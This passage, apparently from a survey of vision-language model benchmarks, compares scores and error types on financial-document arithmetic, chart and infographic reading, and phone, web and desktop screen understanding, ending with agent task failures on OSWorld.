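|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.9 | 71.9 | 64.5 |
| TAT-LLM 7B, own calculation | 48.5 | 58.7 | 54.8 |
| TAT-LLM 7B, external calculation | 65.1 | 76.5 | 71.4 |
| TAT-LLM 70B, own calculation | 70.1 | 76.6 | 71.7 |
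| TAT-LLM 70B, external calculation | 76.8 | 81.4 | 76.6 |

Using an external calculator raised the small model's scores by about 17 points, and with it the small model beat GPT-4 on all three benchmarks. The large model gained 5 to 7 points, less than the small model, because it made fewer errors on its own.

GPT-4 was graded too generously on TAT-QA and TAT-DQA because the scale of its answers (such as thousands or millions) was always assumed to be right, whereas TAT-LLM had to predict the scale. About a third of TAT-QA's test answers are in thousands or millions, so the assumption could have hidden many errors. TableVQA-Bench also ignores scale.

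On TAT-DQA, TAT-LLM received only the text of the pages, not the images. Its score of 76.6% therefore measures an OCR pipeline and doesn't show how well a VLM would read the pages directly.

A more flexible method has the model write a short Python program, which a computer then runs. Tan, Seng and colleagues (2025), in *Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering*, compared this method with written steps alone and with written steps whose arithmetic is redone by a calculator. The researchers, who work at American Express, used the numerical questions in the two development sets and did not name their models. These are the percentages of correct answers for the stronger model.

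| Questions | Written steps | Steps with calculator | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-QA, whole-number answers | 91.5 | 93.2 | 92.5 |
| TAT-QA, decimal answers | 78.6 | 87.8 | 91.7 |
| FinQA, whole-number answers | 79.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| FinQA, decimal answers | 69.7 | 71.7 | 68.9 |

On TAT-QA, code raised accuracy by 13 points for decimal answers but by only 1 point for whole numbers, as expected if the model was choosing the right figures but making mistakes in long division. On FinQA, the calculator helped only slightly with decimals, and code lowered the score for both decimals and whole numbers. Most of the stronger model's remaining errors on FinQA must therefore have had causes other than arithmetic.

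Tan and colleagues prefer the calculator for safety. A program written by a model could delete files, whereas their calculator needs only numbers, brackets and the four basic operations.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a model could correct itself by criticising its own answer. An earlier study had reported gains from this method, but had used it only when the first answer was wrong, which nobody would know in practice. When they applied it to every question, the model changed right answers to wrong ones about as often as the reverse.

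### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The official leaderboards have hardly changed since TAT-LLM. At the end of 2025, its 70-billion-parameter version still led NExT++'s *TAT QA* page with an exact match of 81.4% and an F1 of 88.4%. It also led the *TAT DQA* page in January 2026, with 76.5% and 83.9%. These scores are close to the human ones, but they don't show what current models can do, because neither list has an entry newer than January 2024 or includes a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Teams have to email their predictions to the organisers to be listed, and developers of newer models seem not to have done so.

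In *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning*, Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues (2025) describe FINDER, a system that uses a small language model to extract the relevant facts, picks worked examples that suit the question and has GPT-4 write Python code. FINDER answered 75.32% of FinQA's test questions correctly, compared with 69.38% when they ran GPT-4 with an ordinary code-writing prompt. TAT-LLM had already reached 76.81%, although they call FINDER's result a new record.

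Wizwand's *Financial Document QA on FinQA (test)*, a page of published results, ranked FinAgent-RAG first in May 2026, also with 76.81%. Another Wizwand page, *SOTA Financial Reasoning benchmarks and papers with code*, lists a top FinQA score of 77.1%, for QianfanHuijin-70B. The site may combine results from different test procedures, so these figures are only a rough guide.

The best listed FinQA score has stayed near 77% for more than two years, about 14 points below the professionals' score. This is weak evidence that language models have reached their limit, because FinAgent-RAG uses DeepSeek-V3, which is far behind the strongest models of late 2026, and newer models have eliminated most of the errors on other table benchmarks by reasoning through their answers. Wrong reference answers may also be lowering scores.

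### Which errors a calculator removes

The wrong answers below show five kinds of error. The second and third come from published error analyses, and the others use the Microsoft table.

| Error | Example | Wrong answer | Right answer | Does a calculator fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong evidence | Uses the row for server products and cloud services, 32,622, as commercial cloud revenue | 25.92% | 30.28% | No |
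| Wrong operation | Subtracts 125 from 201 but does not divide by 125 | 76 | 60.8% | No |
| Wrong sign | Subtracts the later year from the earlier one | 8,346 | −8,346 | No |
| Wrong scale | Divides 38.1 by 125,843 | 0.03% | 30.28% | Only if the formula converts the scale |
| Arithmetic slip | Drops 100 when subtracting 5,134 from 110,360 | 105,126 | 105,226 | Yes |

A calculator reliably removes only arithmetic errors. If the model chooses the wrong formula, the calculator will still compute it correctly, and the precise result may look more trustworthy than it should.

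For three models in this section, the developers sorted errors by cause. All three models used a program for the arithmetic, so the errors below occurred despite exact calculation. Each column is based on 100 errors.

| Cause | TAGOP on TAT-QA | MHST on TAT-DQA | TAT-LLM 7B on FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, missing or extra evidence | 84% | 62% | 71% |
| Wrong formula or number order | 13% | 34% | 29% |
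| Wrong scale | 3% | 4% | Not counted |

Problems with evidence caused the most errors in every case, though about half of MHST's errors in the evidence row were text answers that began or ended at the wrong word. These models are old, and the proportions could be quite different for current ones.

Finding the right evidence requires some understanding of how companies report. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) warns that both people and models easily mistake one division's figures for those of the whole company, especially when a table appears in a section about that division. More text also gives a model more chances to pick the wrong number. According to *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4's error rate roughly doubled when it worked from full annual reports instead of FinQA's short extracts.

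Choosing the operation may require knowledge that the report does not contain, such as the formula for gross profit margin (gross profit divided by revenue). A model can also choose the correct formula but put the wrong numbers into it. When asked for a company's average cash flow over three years, TAT-LLM used 957.4 twice and left out 950.4, so it got 894.6 instead of 892.3. The error is only 0.26%, so a chart benchmark with a 5% margin would accept the answer. *FinMMDocR* (2025), a newer benchmark that tests financial calculation from page images as well as extracted text, allows 0.2% and would narrowly reject it.

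Sign errors made up 19% of MHST's mistakes. In one, a company's raw materials fell from 45,333 to 36,987, and the model reported the change as 8,346 instead of −8,346. Reversing the years in a percentage change makes the size wrong as well as the sign, because it also changes the denominator. Short-term investments that grew from 11,303 to 17,779 rose by 57.3%, but MHST's formula gave a fall of 36.4%.

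The sign can also depend on what an amount represents. Accountants record amounts as debits or credits, and a model that confuses the two may add a figure it should subtract. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026) tested whether models could tell debits from credits. Qwen3.8-27B was right 95.7% of the time, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only 80.6%. The test did not involve calculation, but it suggests that some current models would get signs wrong for this reason.

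Scale errors are easy to miss in testing because scale often cancels out. Both gaming figures in the growth-rate example are in millions, so a model that missed the table's header would still get 9.98%. Scale matters when the answer is an amount of money or when the inputs are in different units. MHST once subtracted 1,202 from 1,500 correctly but gave the answer as 298 thousand instead of 298 million. Code can prevent such errors if the model records the unit of every number and converts the numbers to a common unit before calculating, but the model still has to find each unit on the page.

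Any of these errors can spread when one result feeds into the next. *FinanceReasoning* (2025) includes a set of hard problems whose solutions average about ten operations, compared with the one or two steps typical of FinQA. *FrontierFinance* (2026) requires complete financial models of the kind that bankers use to price acquisitions, with projections over many years. In such a model, one revenue figure entered in thousands instead of millions would distort every figure that depends on it, even if the arithmetic were correct.

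## Infographics and charts

Financial reports print the numbers needed for a calculation, but a chart may show them only as heights, lengths or angles, so the reader has to measure these against a scale before doing any arithmetic.

### What graphics add to text

In a bar or line chart, position shows the value, and colour usually shows which series a mark belongs to. Size can stand for an amount, as with circles on a map of cities, and an arrow can show that money flows from one box to another. Infographics, which combine text, charts and pictures to explain a topic, also use icons. A row of ten human figures with three in red means 30%, even if "30%" isn't printed. An OCR pipeline normally keeps only the words and printed numbers.

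Suppose a bar chart has gridlines at 20 and 40 that are 100 pixels apart, and a bar ends 60 pixels above the lower one. Its value is

20 + (60 ÷ 100) × (40 − 20) = 32.

A reader who misjudges the end of the bar by 5 pixels is off by 1, or about 3%. If each visual token covers 28 by 28 pixels, fewer than four tokens fit between the gridlines, so a model needs to work out where the bar ends within a token.

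On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios. Halfway between gridlines at 10 and 100, the value is

10^1.5 = √(10 × 100) ≈ 32,

and not 55, the ordinary midpoint. Anyone who overlooks the logarithmic scale gives an answer that is 74% too high. Small slips also cost more. With these gridlines 100 pixels apart, a reading 5 pixels too high is 12% too much. Relaxed accuracy, with its 5% margin, would forgive an error of 8 pixels on the first chart but only 2 on the second.

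Logarithmic axes often label gridlines with powers of ten, with the exponents in tiny raised digits. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists models' answers to questions from CharXiv, a benchmark of scientific charts. One question asks for the lowest label on a vertical axis, which is 10^−2. Among the older models, SPHINX-V2-13B answered 10, a thousand times too high, and Qwen-VL-Plus answered 10^−8.

### InfographicVQA

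Mathew, Bagal and colleagues, who also built DocVQA, introduced the standard test for infographics in *InfographicVQA* (2021). They collected 5,485 images from 2,594 websites by searching for the word "infographics". They first tried a crowdsourcing site, but more than 40% of the questions and answers were faulty, so they trained 13 workers, who wrote 30,035 questions. For the validation and test splits, a second worker answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the team dropped the 1.9% that this worker could not answer.

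The second worker also labelled each question by the evidence it relies on (text, a table or list, a figure, a map, or the look of the page, such as the colour of a hat) and the operation it requires (counting, arithmetic, sorting or none). The workers also recorded whether the answer was one piece of text in the image, several pieces, words from the question, or a number that the reader has to work out. In one example of the last type, the infographic shows that 77% of workers work from home, and the question is what percentage do not.

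Two volunteers scored 0.980 on ANLS and matched a reference answer exactly 95.7% of the time. The best model in the original study scored 0.272 on ANLS and matched exactly 19.7% of the time. It used the extracted text and the position of each word, and it did slightly worse on the test questions when the researchers added image features. Their object detectors, developed for photographs and page layouts, found few objects in infographics. The winning system in a competition the same year scored 0.612 on ANLS (Tito, Mathew and colleagues, 2021, *ICDAR 2021 Competition on Document Visual Question Answering*).

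Many of the questions don't require a model to see the graphics. For 57% of the test questions, the OCR text contained the answer word for word, but this figure is a poor measure of how many questions a model can answer from text. It includes questions where the right number is in the text but only an icon shows what it refers to, and others where a short answer such as "3", the most common one, appears by chance. It also leaves out questions whose answers a model can derive from the text, as with 100 − 77 = 23.

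DISCO's OCR pipeline gives a better estimate of how much of InfographicVQA can be answered from extracted text alone. Its responses contained the reference answer 75% of the time and scored 0.629 on ANLS, which suggests a share between three fifths and three quarters. Reading the images directly raised the first score by only three points.

The strongest current models would presumably do better than the ones in DISCO. Only about 1% of the questions were answered incorrectly by every small model in DatBench's audit, so few seem to be beyond current technology.

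### From ChartQA to ChartQAPro

ChartQA takes its bar, line and pie charts from Statista, Pew Research, Our World in Data and the OECD. Crowd workers wrote some of its questions, and a language model generated others from human-written summaries of the charts, according to *ChartLens* (2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scored 90.5% on the benchmark.

Models can answer many ChartQA questions without measuring anything, because most of the charts print their values next to the bars or lines. In *ChartMuseum*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write down the text and colours on each ChartQA chart without seeing the question. The model then answered 74.1% of the questions correctly from these notes alone, compared with 87.4% when it had the image.

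*ChartQAPro* was a response to these limits. It has 1,341 charts from 157 websites, including 258 dashboards and 190 infographics. Some of its 1,948 questions build on earlier ones in a conversation, pose a hypothetical or can't be answered from the chart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell to 55.8%, while people scored 85%. The best open model in the study, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 37.2%, and none of the three models built for charts reached 14%. These scores date from early 2025.

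Claude scored lower on ordinary charts (54.6%) than on dashboards (57.4%) or infographics (59.3%), so complicated layouts do not seem to explain the fall in its score. The type of question mattered more, since Claude got 78% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 44% of the conversational ones.

Faulty questions explain part of the drop, but probably not most of it. The annotators initially agreed on only 66% of the answers. They resolved the disagreements they found, but GPT-5.2 later flagged 17% of the questions as unusable in DatBench's audit. Even if Claude failed all of those, its score on the rest would be about 67%, still 23 points below its ChartQA score.

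### CharXiv, ChartMuseum and Chartography

CharXiv uses 2,323 charts from scientific papers. Its descriptive questions cover basic elements such as axis labels, and its reasoning questions require combining several elements. Leading models of 2026 score above 90% on the public questions. Mercor, a company that makes evaluations for AI developers, also tested them on an extended version with held-out material.

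| Model | Public CharXiv | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 82.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 94.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1% | 82.9% |

All four models lost 9 to 12 points, and GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol disappeared. Developers may have trained their models on the public charts or similar ones, or Mercor's questions may be harder. Either way, differences of two or three points on the public version are no basis for choosing a model. If wrong answer keys limit scores, the limit must be above the four models' nearly equal scores, because Muse Spark 1.1 reached 86.4%.

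ChartMuseum distinguishes questions that a model can answer by reading printed text from questions that require it to compare shapes. Thirteen computer scientists wrote its 1,162 questions about 928 images without help from a language model. Each question has at least four possible answers, exactly one of which is correct. When a chart has no printed numbers, the writers asked for comparisons instead of estimated values to avoid a margin of error.

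| | Visual questions | Text questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.2% | – | 93.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 52.6% | 89.4% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.6% | 88.6% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 30.4% | 68.3% | 38.5% |

The human scores come from majority votes among three people on a sample of 100 questions, so one person alone might score lower. But the models' gap of 35 points or more between text and visual questions doesn't depend on the human scores.

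GPT-5 mini still leads the official ChartMuseum leaderboard, which lists no models from 2026. Surge AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, reports that several models now exceed 80%, but does not name them. The claim is plausible given the pace of progress, though Surge publishes a harder test and so has a reason to call older ones easy.

*Chartography* (2026) uses specialised charts such as survival curves, contour maps and wind roses. Clinicians, engineers and other professionals wrote the questions and set an acceptable range for each answer based on how precisely a person can read the chart. One question asks for the median height of a four-year-old girl on a growth chart. The answer is 100.5 cm, and the benchmark accepts 100 to 101 cm. ChartQA's 5% margin would accept anything from about 95.5 to 105.5 cm, a range that includes both short and tall girls of that age.

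When Surge launched Chartography, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 45%. By November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had reached 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%, compared with 27.3% for Claude Opus 5. Some of these gains may come from familiarity with the test, since Surge has published all the tasks. Chartography still separates the best models, though, whereas the excerpts from CharXiv and ChartMuseum that once looked difficult now provide little information about them.

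### How models misread charts

Tang and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 50 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, leaving out the text questions. They also checked which skills a random sample of 50 questions required. A question can require several skills, and an answer can contain several errors.

| Skill or cause | Questions that require it | Claude's errors | Gemini's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
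| Picking out marks by colour, shape or pattern | 20% | 34% | 28% |
| Comparing sizes, heights or positions | 50% | 28% | 26% |
| Following a line or arrow | 26% | 14% | 12% |
| Reading a position on an axis | 22% | 6% | 28% |
| Unsuitable method | – | 16% | 2% |
| Text, arithmetic or misread question | – | 6% | 2% |

The first row includes legend confusion, where a model reads the legend correctly but matches it to the wrong line, perhaps because two series are similar shades of blue. For both models, the share of wrong answers with this kind of error was larger than the share of questions that required the skill. The pattern was reversed for questions that required comparison. With samples of 50, this is only a rough indication that matching marks to a legend is harder for models than judging which bar is taller.

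ChartMuseum understates how often models misread values because it avoids questions that call for an estimate. ChartQAPro examined 150 answers and found that commercial models struggled most with seeing the data correctly, especially on crowded charts and charts without printed values. Surge describes models that followed the correct curve but read its peak two gridlines too low, or assigned a place on a map to the neighbouring contour band. Three-dimensional surface plots had some of the lowest scores, and none of the models tested at launch used the projected gridlines that help people read them.

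Models can also get comparisons wrong by estimating values unnecessarily. A person can see which of two bars is taller, but a model may estimate both values and compare the estimates. If the bars stand at 31 and 32 and the model reads them as 33 and 32, it picks the wrong one. Three of Gemini's 14 axis errors came from questions it could have answered by comparing sizes directly.

Evans, Naiman and colleagues (2026), in *Do you "see" what I "see"?*, found that versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude all counted the bars of a histogram well when there were few, but increasingly undercounted as the number rose. More reasoning reduced the spread of the errors. They generated 200 figures in the style of scientific papers, about 41% of them with several panels, and analysed 33,560 answers. On one of Surge's flow diagrams, every model tested found the largest flow into a sector but missed the three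 thinner ones beside it.

The October 2026 study by Evans and colleagues also tested how models handle figures with several panels. The models usually counted the panels correctly, but some became worse at identifying the chart type as the number of panels increased. Gemini and GPT mini with high reasoning stayed about as accurate. Most models misread vertical axis labels more often than horizontal ones, perhaps because the text is rotated or because the models confused it with the label of a colour scale.

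These results do not prove that the models mixed up the panels. None of the questions required combining values from several panels, and each panel in a crowded figure gets fewer pixels, so it would be harder to read even if the model had found the right one. Most of the models were cheaper versions, and stronger ones may do better.

Tang and colleagues' experiment with artificial charts is more telling because the charts contained no text. They showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet four to nine histograms and asked, for example, which ones had a long tail to the left. As they added histograms, Claude's accuracy fell steadily, whether the histograms had separate panels or overlapped in one, while people's accuracy hardly changed.

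A model may also answer from what similar charts usually show instead of from the chart it is given. For example, if a chart of ice-cream sales in Australia peaks in January, a model that associates ice cream with July might answer "July", even though sales are lowest that month. Neither ChartMuseum's error categories nor Surge's list counts such cases, and the wrong answer looks the same as an ordinary misreading.

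DatBench's small models answered many CharXiv questions without the image, which suggests that models have strong expectations about charts. Guessing from these expectations raises a model's score on typical charts and lowers it on unusual ones. A tester could measure the effect by redrawing the same charts with altered data and counting how often a model still gives the original answer.

### Cropping, zooming and code

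Developers often argue that these are problems of perception, which tools can correct. A model with image tools can crop one panel, enlarge it, or write a program that finds the row of pixels where a bar ends. *ChartAgent*, for example, is designed for charts without printed values. It cuts out single bars or pie slices, locates the axes and draws marks on the image.

On the bar chart described earlier, a program that located both gridlines and the top of the bar would return exactly 32. But the model still has to match each gridline with its label and recognise the type of scale. If it treated the logarithmic axis as linear, the program would return 55, which is precise but wrong.

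The strongest evidence that tools help comes from CharXiv's reasoning questions. The first two rows below are from jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5. The other rows are from the original ChartMuseum and ChartQAPro studies.

| Help | Benchmark | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | CharXiv, reasoning | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.5% | 89.9% |
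| Tools | CharXiv, reasoning | Claude Fable 5 | 88.9% | 93.5% |
| Extended thinking | ChartMuseum | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3% | 61.7% |
| Code instead of written steps | ChartQAPro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.8% | 48.1% |
| Code instead of written steps | ChartQAPro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.7% | 51.4% |
| Code instead of written steps | ChartQAPro | GPT-4o | 41.7% | 40.5% |

Tools eliminated 48% of Opus 4.8's errors and 41% of Fable 5's. With tools, the weaker model scored one point higher than the stronger model did without them. Comparing chart scores therefore means little unless both models had the same tools.

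In the ChartQAPro tests, the model read the chart's values itself and wrote code only to calculate with them, so the code could not correct a misread bar.

Longer reasoning does not always help models read charts. Writing out steps improved results on ChartQAPro, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 43.6% with direct answers. But on ChartMuseum, where the prompt already asked for steps, extended thinking added only 1.4 points. Surge found that longer reasoning often preserved an early misreading instead of correcting it. TableVista's tables, unlike these charts, had printed values, so rechecking a cell can reveal a mistake.

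The gain from tools on CharXiv would probably be smaller elsewhere. The CharXiv scores are for the public questions, on which other models scored about ten points higher than on Mercor's version. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as able to extract precise numbers from detailed scientific figures. Its scores on CharXiv, which uses charts from research papers, support that, but it scored only 34.8% on Chartography, which uses the kinds of charts that engineers and doctors work with.

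Some of the difference comes from rules that no image tool can supply. One Chartography question asks how wide a bed of protective stones must be where water leaves a 48-inch pipe at 73 cubic feet per second. The design chart has a curve for that pipe, but it starts at a higher flow. Engineers in this case use the lowest plotted value, which gives 30 feet. Most models instead extended the curve below its plotted range, an error that enlarging the image would not have prevented.

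## App, web and desktop screens

Unlike a chart, a screen changes with every click and often shows only part of what the program holds. Suppose an accounting program lists 40 invoices but shows only 12 at a time, and 5 of the 12 on screen are marked "Unpaid". A model asked how many invoices are unpaid can read all 12 rows correctly and still give the wrong answer, because the other 28 are out of view. A short scroll bar may be the only sign that they exist.

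A row of small, unlabelled icons sits above the list. One looks like a funnel and filters the list. If its background is slightly darker than the others, a filter is already on and some invoices are hidden. An "Approve" button is pale grey because it is disabled. OCR software would extract the word "Approve" but not the fact that the button can't be pressed. The state of an interface includes what is selected, switched on, disabled or still loading.

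Windows can also overlap, so a model has to work out which program a piece of text belongs to. *OS-MAP* (2025) describes an agent (a model that operates a computer with mouse and keyboard) that mistook the system's activities window for the Chrome browser and tried to search in it. Misreading a screen can also do more harm than misreading a printout, because an agent can act on the text. If it mistakes "Approve" for "Archive", it may click the wrong button and release a payment.

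Benchmarks for app, web and desktop screens test whether a model can answer questions about a screen, give the position of the element an instruction refers to (element location), and complete whole tasks. Completing tasks depends on the first two abilities and also requires planning and checking.

### Questions about phone screens

*ScreenQA* (Hsiao, Zubach and colleagues, 2022) contains 85,984 questions about 35,352 phone screens from RICO, a 2017 collection of about 66,000 app screenshots. RICO stores each screenshot with the app's view hierarchy, an internal list of the elements on the screen. The team first removed non-English apps and about 13,000 screenshots that did not match their view hierarchies, usually because the screen had changed between the two recordings.

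For each remaining screenshot, one annotator wrote up to five questions and another added up to three. The questions had to sound like an ordinary user's, and the answers had to be readable from the screen without counting, calculating or comparing. The largest group, 18%, concerns selections and settings, such as "Which option is selected?" Another 12% ask for a quantity, 10% for the app's name and 9% for a date or time. RICO's software opened newly installed apps without logging in, so login pages are common, and questions about names and email addresses appear more often than they would in daily use.

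A different annotator then answered each question by marking the elements that contain the answer and writing a full sentence. Three people answered each question in the test set. The language model PaLM 2 produced a list of short answers for each question so that different ways of writing the same answer, such as "09/24" and "September 24th", all count.

PaLM 2 worked only from the text of the question and answer, without the screenshot, which may have made some answer keys too lenient. Its instructions include a worked example about a rest interval displayed as "00:34", for which the accepted answers include both "34 seconds" and "34 minutes", so one of them is wrong by a factor of 60. Hsiao and colleagues checked the lists of accepted answers with simple rules and reviewed a random sample, which would not catch every such case.

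ScreenQA scores four forms of answer. The table gives an example of each for the question "What's the time?", along with the scores of two small models that the team trained on the data set.

| Answer form | Example | Metric | ScreenAI 5B | PaliGemma 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 10:00 a.m. | Exact match | 90.7 | 89.4 |
| Full sentence | The time is 10 a.m. | ROUGE-L | 91.9 | 90.1 |
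| Supporting elements | "10:00", "AM" | Exact match | 87.0 | 86.1 |
| Supporting elements with boxes | The same, each with its position | Box F1 | 94.2 | 88.8 |

ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Box F1 combines the share of the model's boxes that are correct with the share of the correct boxes that the model found. For every metric, the scorer compares the answer with each reference and keeps the best score.

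A box counts as right if its overlap with the reference box, divided by the total area that the two cover together, is more than 0.1. This is a low threshold, and Hsiao and colleagues chose it because the reference boxes are inconsistent. Some come from the view hierarchy and include a lot of empty space, while annotators drew others tightly around the text. If the reference is a settings row of 1,000 by 150 pixels and the model marks only the word "off", 100 by 50 pixels, the result is

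5,000 ÷ 150,000 = 0.03,

and the model fails although it found the right word. In the other direction, a box with nearly ten times the area of the text can pass. A box score of 94.2 therefore means that the model found roughly the right place, which may not be accurate enough for a click.

Hsiao and colleagues also tested general-purpose models without training them on ScreenQA. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched a short answer exactly 79.8% of the time and GPT-4o 77.8%, about ten points below the small trained models. Part of this gap comes from wording. It shrinks to under seven points under F1, which gives credit for shared words: both general-purpose models scored 86.6 and the trained PaliGemma 93.2. The trained models had also learned the annotators' habits from tens of thousands of examples.

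Models can answer questions about phone screens without very detailed images. PaliGemma's score on short answers rose from 77.5% with images of 224 by 224 pixels to 88.3% at 448 by 448, but only to 89.4% at 896 by 896. Text on a phone has to be large enough to read at arm's length, so most of it stays legible when the image is shrunk.

Nearly 10% of the questions have no answer on the screen. Annotators wrote most of these in a separate round, where they had to ask about something related to the screen but missing from it. One is about the date of version 1.3.1 of an app, which the screen doesn't give. A model should reply that there is no answer. The published tables give one score for all questions, and a model that never declined to answer could still get about 90%, so a high score doesn't prove that a model notices when information is missing. The tables also don't give a separate score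 for questions about selections and settings, which depend most on reading the state of the interface.

### Questions about web pages

WebSRC, a benchmark from 2021, has about 400,000 questions on some 6,400 web pages. It supplies each page's HTML as well as a screenshot, so its scores measure image reading only if the model did not receive the HTML.

*VisualWebBench* (2024) tests the skills involved separately, using seven tasks. In two, the model transcribes a heading or the text of one element. In another two, it points to an element, and in the rest it writes a caption, answers a question about the page or predicts what a click would do. Separate tasks are useful because a model can read the words "Add to basket" correctly but be unable to locate them on the page. Most models of the time were weak at pointing.

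Most published scores for questions about screens are old, perhaps because developers now care more about agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, reports scores for locating elements and completing tasks, but not for any of these three benchmarks.

### Pointing to the right element

In a test of element location, the model receives a screenshot and an instruction such as "open the filter settings" and returns a point. The answer is correct if the point falls inside the box that annotators drew around the target.

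ScreenSpot has 1,272 instructions on more than 600 phone, web and desktop screenshots, according to *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025). A later version, ScreenSpot-v2, corrects ambiguous and wrong labels. Strong models have little left to gain on the original. Qwen3 VL 32B scores 95.8%, the highest of the 13 models on LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot Leaderboard*, which collects published results.

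Icons are harder to locate than text. Wizwand's *GUI Grounding on ScreenSpot Desktop V1* (2026) lists separate results for the desktop screenshots.

| Model | Text targets | Icons and other graphic controls |
|---|---|---|
| UGround-V1-7B | 93.8% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.2% | 70.7% |
| SeeClick | 72.2% | 30.0% |
| CogAgent-18B | 74.2% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4V | 20.2% | 11.8% |

These models are older or small, but all of them did worse on icons than on text targets. A model can find a text target by matching a word in the instruction with the same word on the screen, but to find an icon it has to know, for example, that a funnel means "filter". GPT-4V could transcribe many tables but located only a fifth of the text targets, so reading scores are a poor guide to how well a model can locate things on a screen.

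Professional desktop software makes the task much harder because its controls are tiny compared with the display. An icon of 20 by 20 pixels on a display of 3,840 by 2,160 fills

400 ÷ 8,294,400 = 0.0048%

of the image, or about one part in 20,700. On a phone screen of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, a button 150 pixels square fills 1.1%, a share more than 200 times as large. To hit the desktop icon, the model's answer can be off by at most 10 pixels sideways, which is 0.26% of the screen's width.

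The icon may shrink further before the model receives it. Current Claude models have a limit of 4,784 visual tokens, which reduces the display to about 2,580 by 1,450 pixels. The icon is then 13 pixels wide and covers less than a quarter of one visual token. Under the limit for earlier Claude models, it would be less than 8 pixels wide.

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) tests models on such displays. It covers programming tools, creative software, engineering design, scientific analysis, office programs and operating systems. It has 1,581 instructions across 23 applications, according to LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot Pro Leaderboard*. Icons make up 25 of the 51 targets in Photoshop and 32 of the 45 in the chip-design program Quartus, according to the official *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard*.

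| System | Published | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in the original study | 2025 | 18.9% |
| ScreenSeekeR | 2025 | 48.1% |
| GUI-Spotlight, 7B | October 2025 | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 76.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 87.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 92.7% |

ScreenSeekeR, a method from the original study, shows that the size of the target was a large part of the problem. A strong language model uses its knowledge of software to suggest where the element should be, and the system then searches smaller and smaller parts of the screen. This raised the best score from 18.9% to 48.1% without additional training. When the system crops the screen to a region of 960 by 540 pixels, the icon's share of the image grows sixteenfold and the crop doesn't need to be shrunk. But if the system picks the wrong region, it can't find the right answer. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) also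 narrows its focus step by step, but trains the model to do so, using only 18,500 examples.

GPT-6 Astra reached 92.7% without any such tools. OpenAI published the last three scores in the table together. Judging by these scores, the strongest models appear close to solving ordinary element location, though Astra still missed about 115 of the 1,581 targets.

### What a missed click costs

OSWorld gives an agent a task to complete on a desktop with programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and the image editor GIMP. A program then checks the result. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results for *OSWorld-Verified*, a corrected version of the benchmark. Two of the older entries use OpenAI's o3 for planning. In one, o3 also chose the coordinates, while in the other it worked with Jedi-7B, a small model trained to locate elements on the screen.

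| Maximum number of steps | o3 alone | o3 with Jedi-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9.1% | 42.4% |
| 50 | 17.2% | 50.6% |
| 100 | 23.0% | 51.0% |

Adding the small model more than doubled the share of tasks completed with a limit of 100 steps, and more than quadrupled it with a limit of 15. Neither entry used the program's own list of elements or wrote code to bypass the screen. The two setups may also differ in their prompts, which could explain part of the gap, but a gap this large suggests that o3 often chose the right target and clicked in the wrong place. Extra steps helped o3 alone far more than the combined setup, probably because o3 could try again after a missed click.

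In newer models, one network both plans the actions and chooses where on the screen to perform them. In July 2025, the best verified score for a single model without extra tools was 43.9%, for Claude Sonnet 4. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0%. A table by R&D World (2026) gives Anthropic's own figure as 85.0%.

Fable 5 hit 87.3% of the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro and completed 86% of OSWorld's tasks. At 87.3% accuracy per click, ten clicks in a row would all land only 26% of the time (0.873^10), so evidently most of the clicks in OSWorld are easy or the model can recover from some misses. OSWorld's everyday programs have larger buttons than the engineering software in ScreenSpot-Pro, and an agent that sees the wrong menu open can close it and try again.

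*OSWorld 2.0* has much longer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. On the tasks that run without internet access, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores include partial credit, so they are not the percentage of tasks completed. Astra led Sol by 16 points on ScreenSpot-Pro but by 7 here. More accurate pointing no longer seems to bring an equally large gain in task performance, although the two models differ in many other ways.

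### Why computer tasks fail

In one OSWorld task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add a row of monthly totals to a spreadsheet and draw a line chart. At step 21, the chart dialog had "Points Only" highlighted. The text was legible and the agent intended to use "Points and Lines", but it wrongly concluded that this option was already selected. It continued through the remaining dialogs and produced a chart of unconnected dots.

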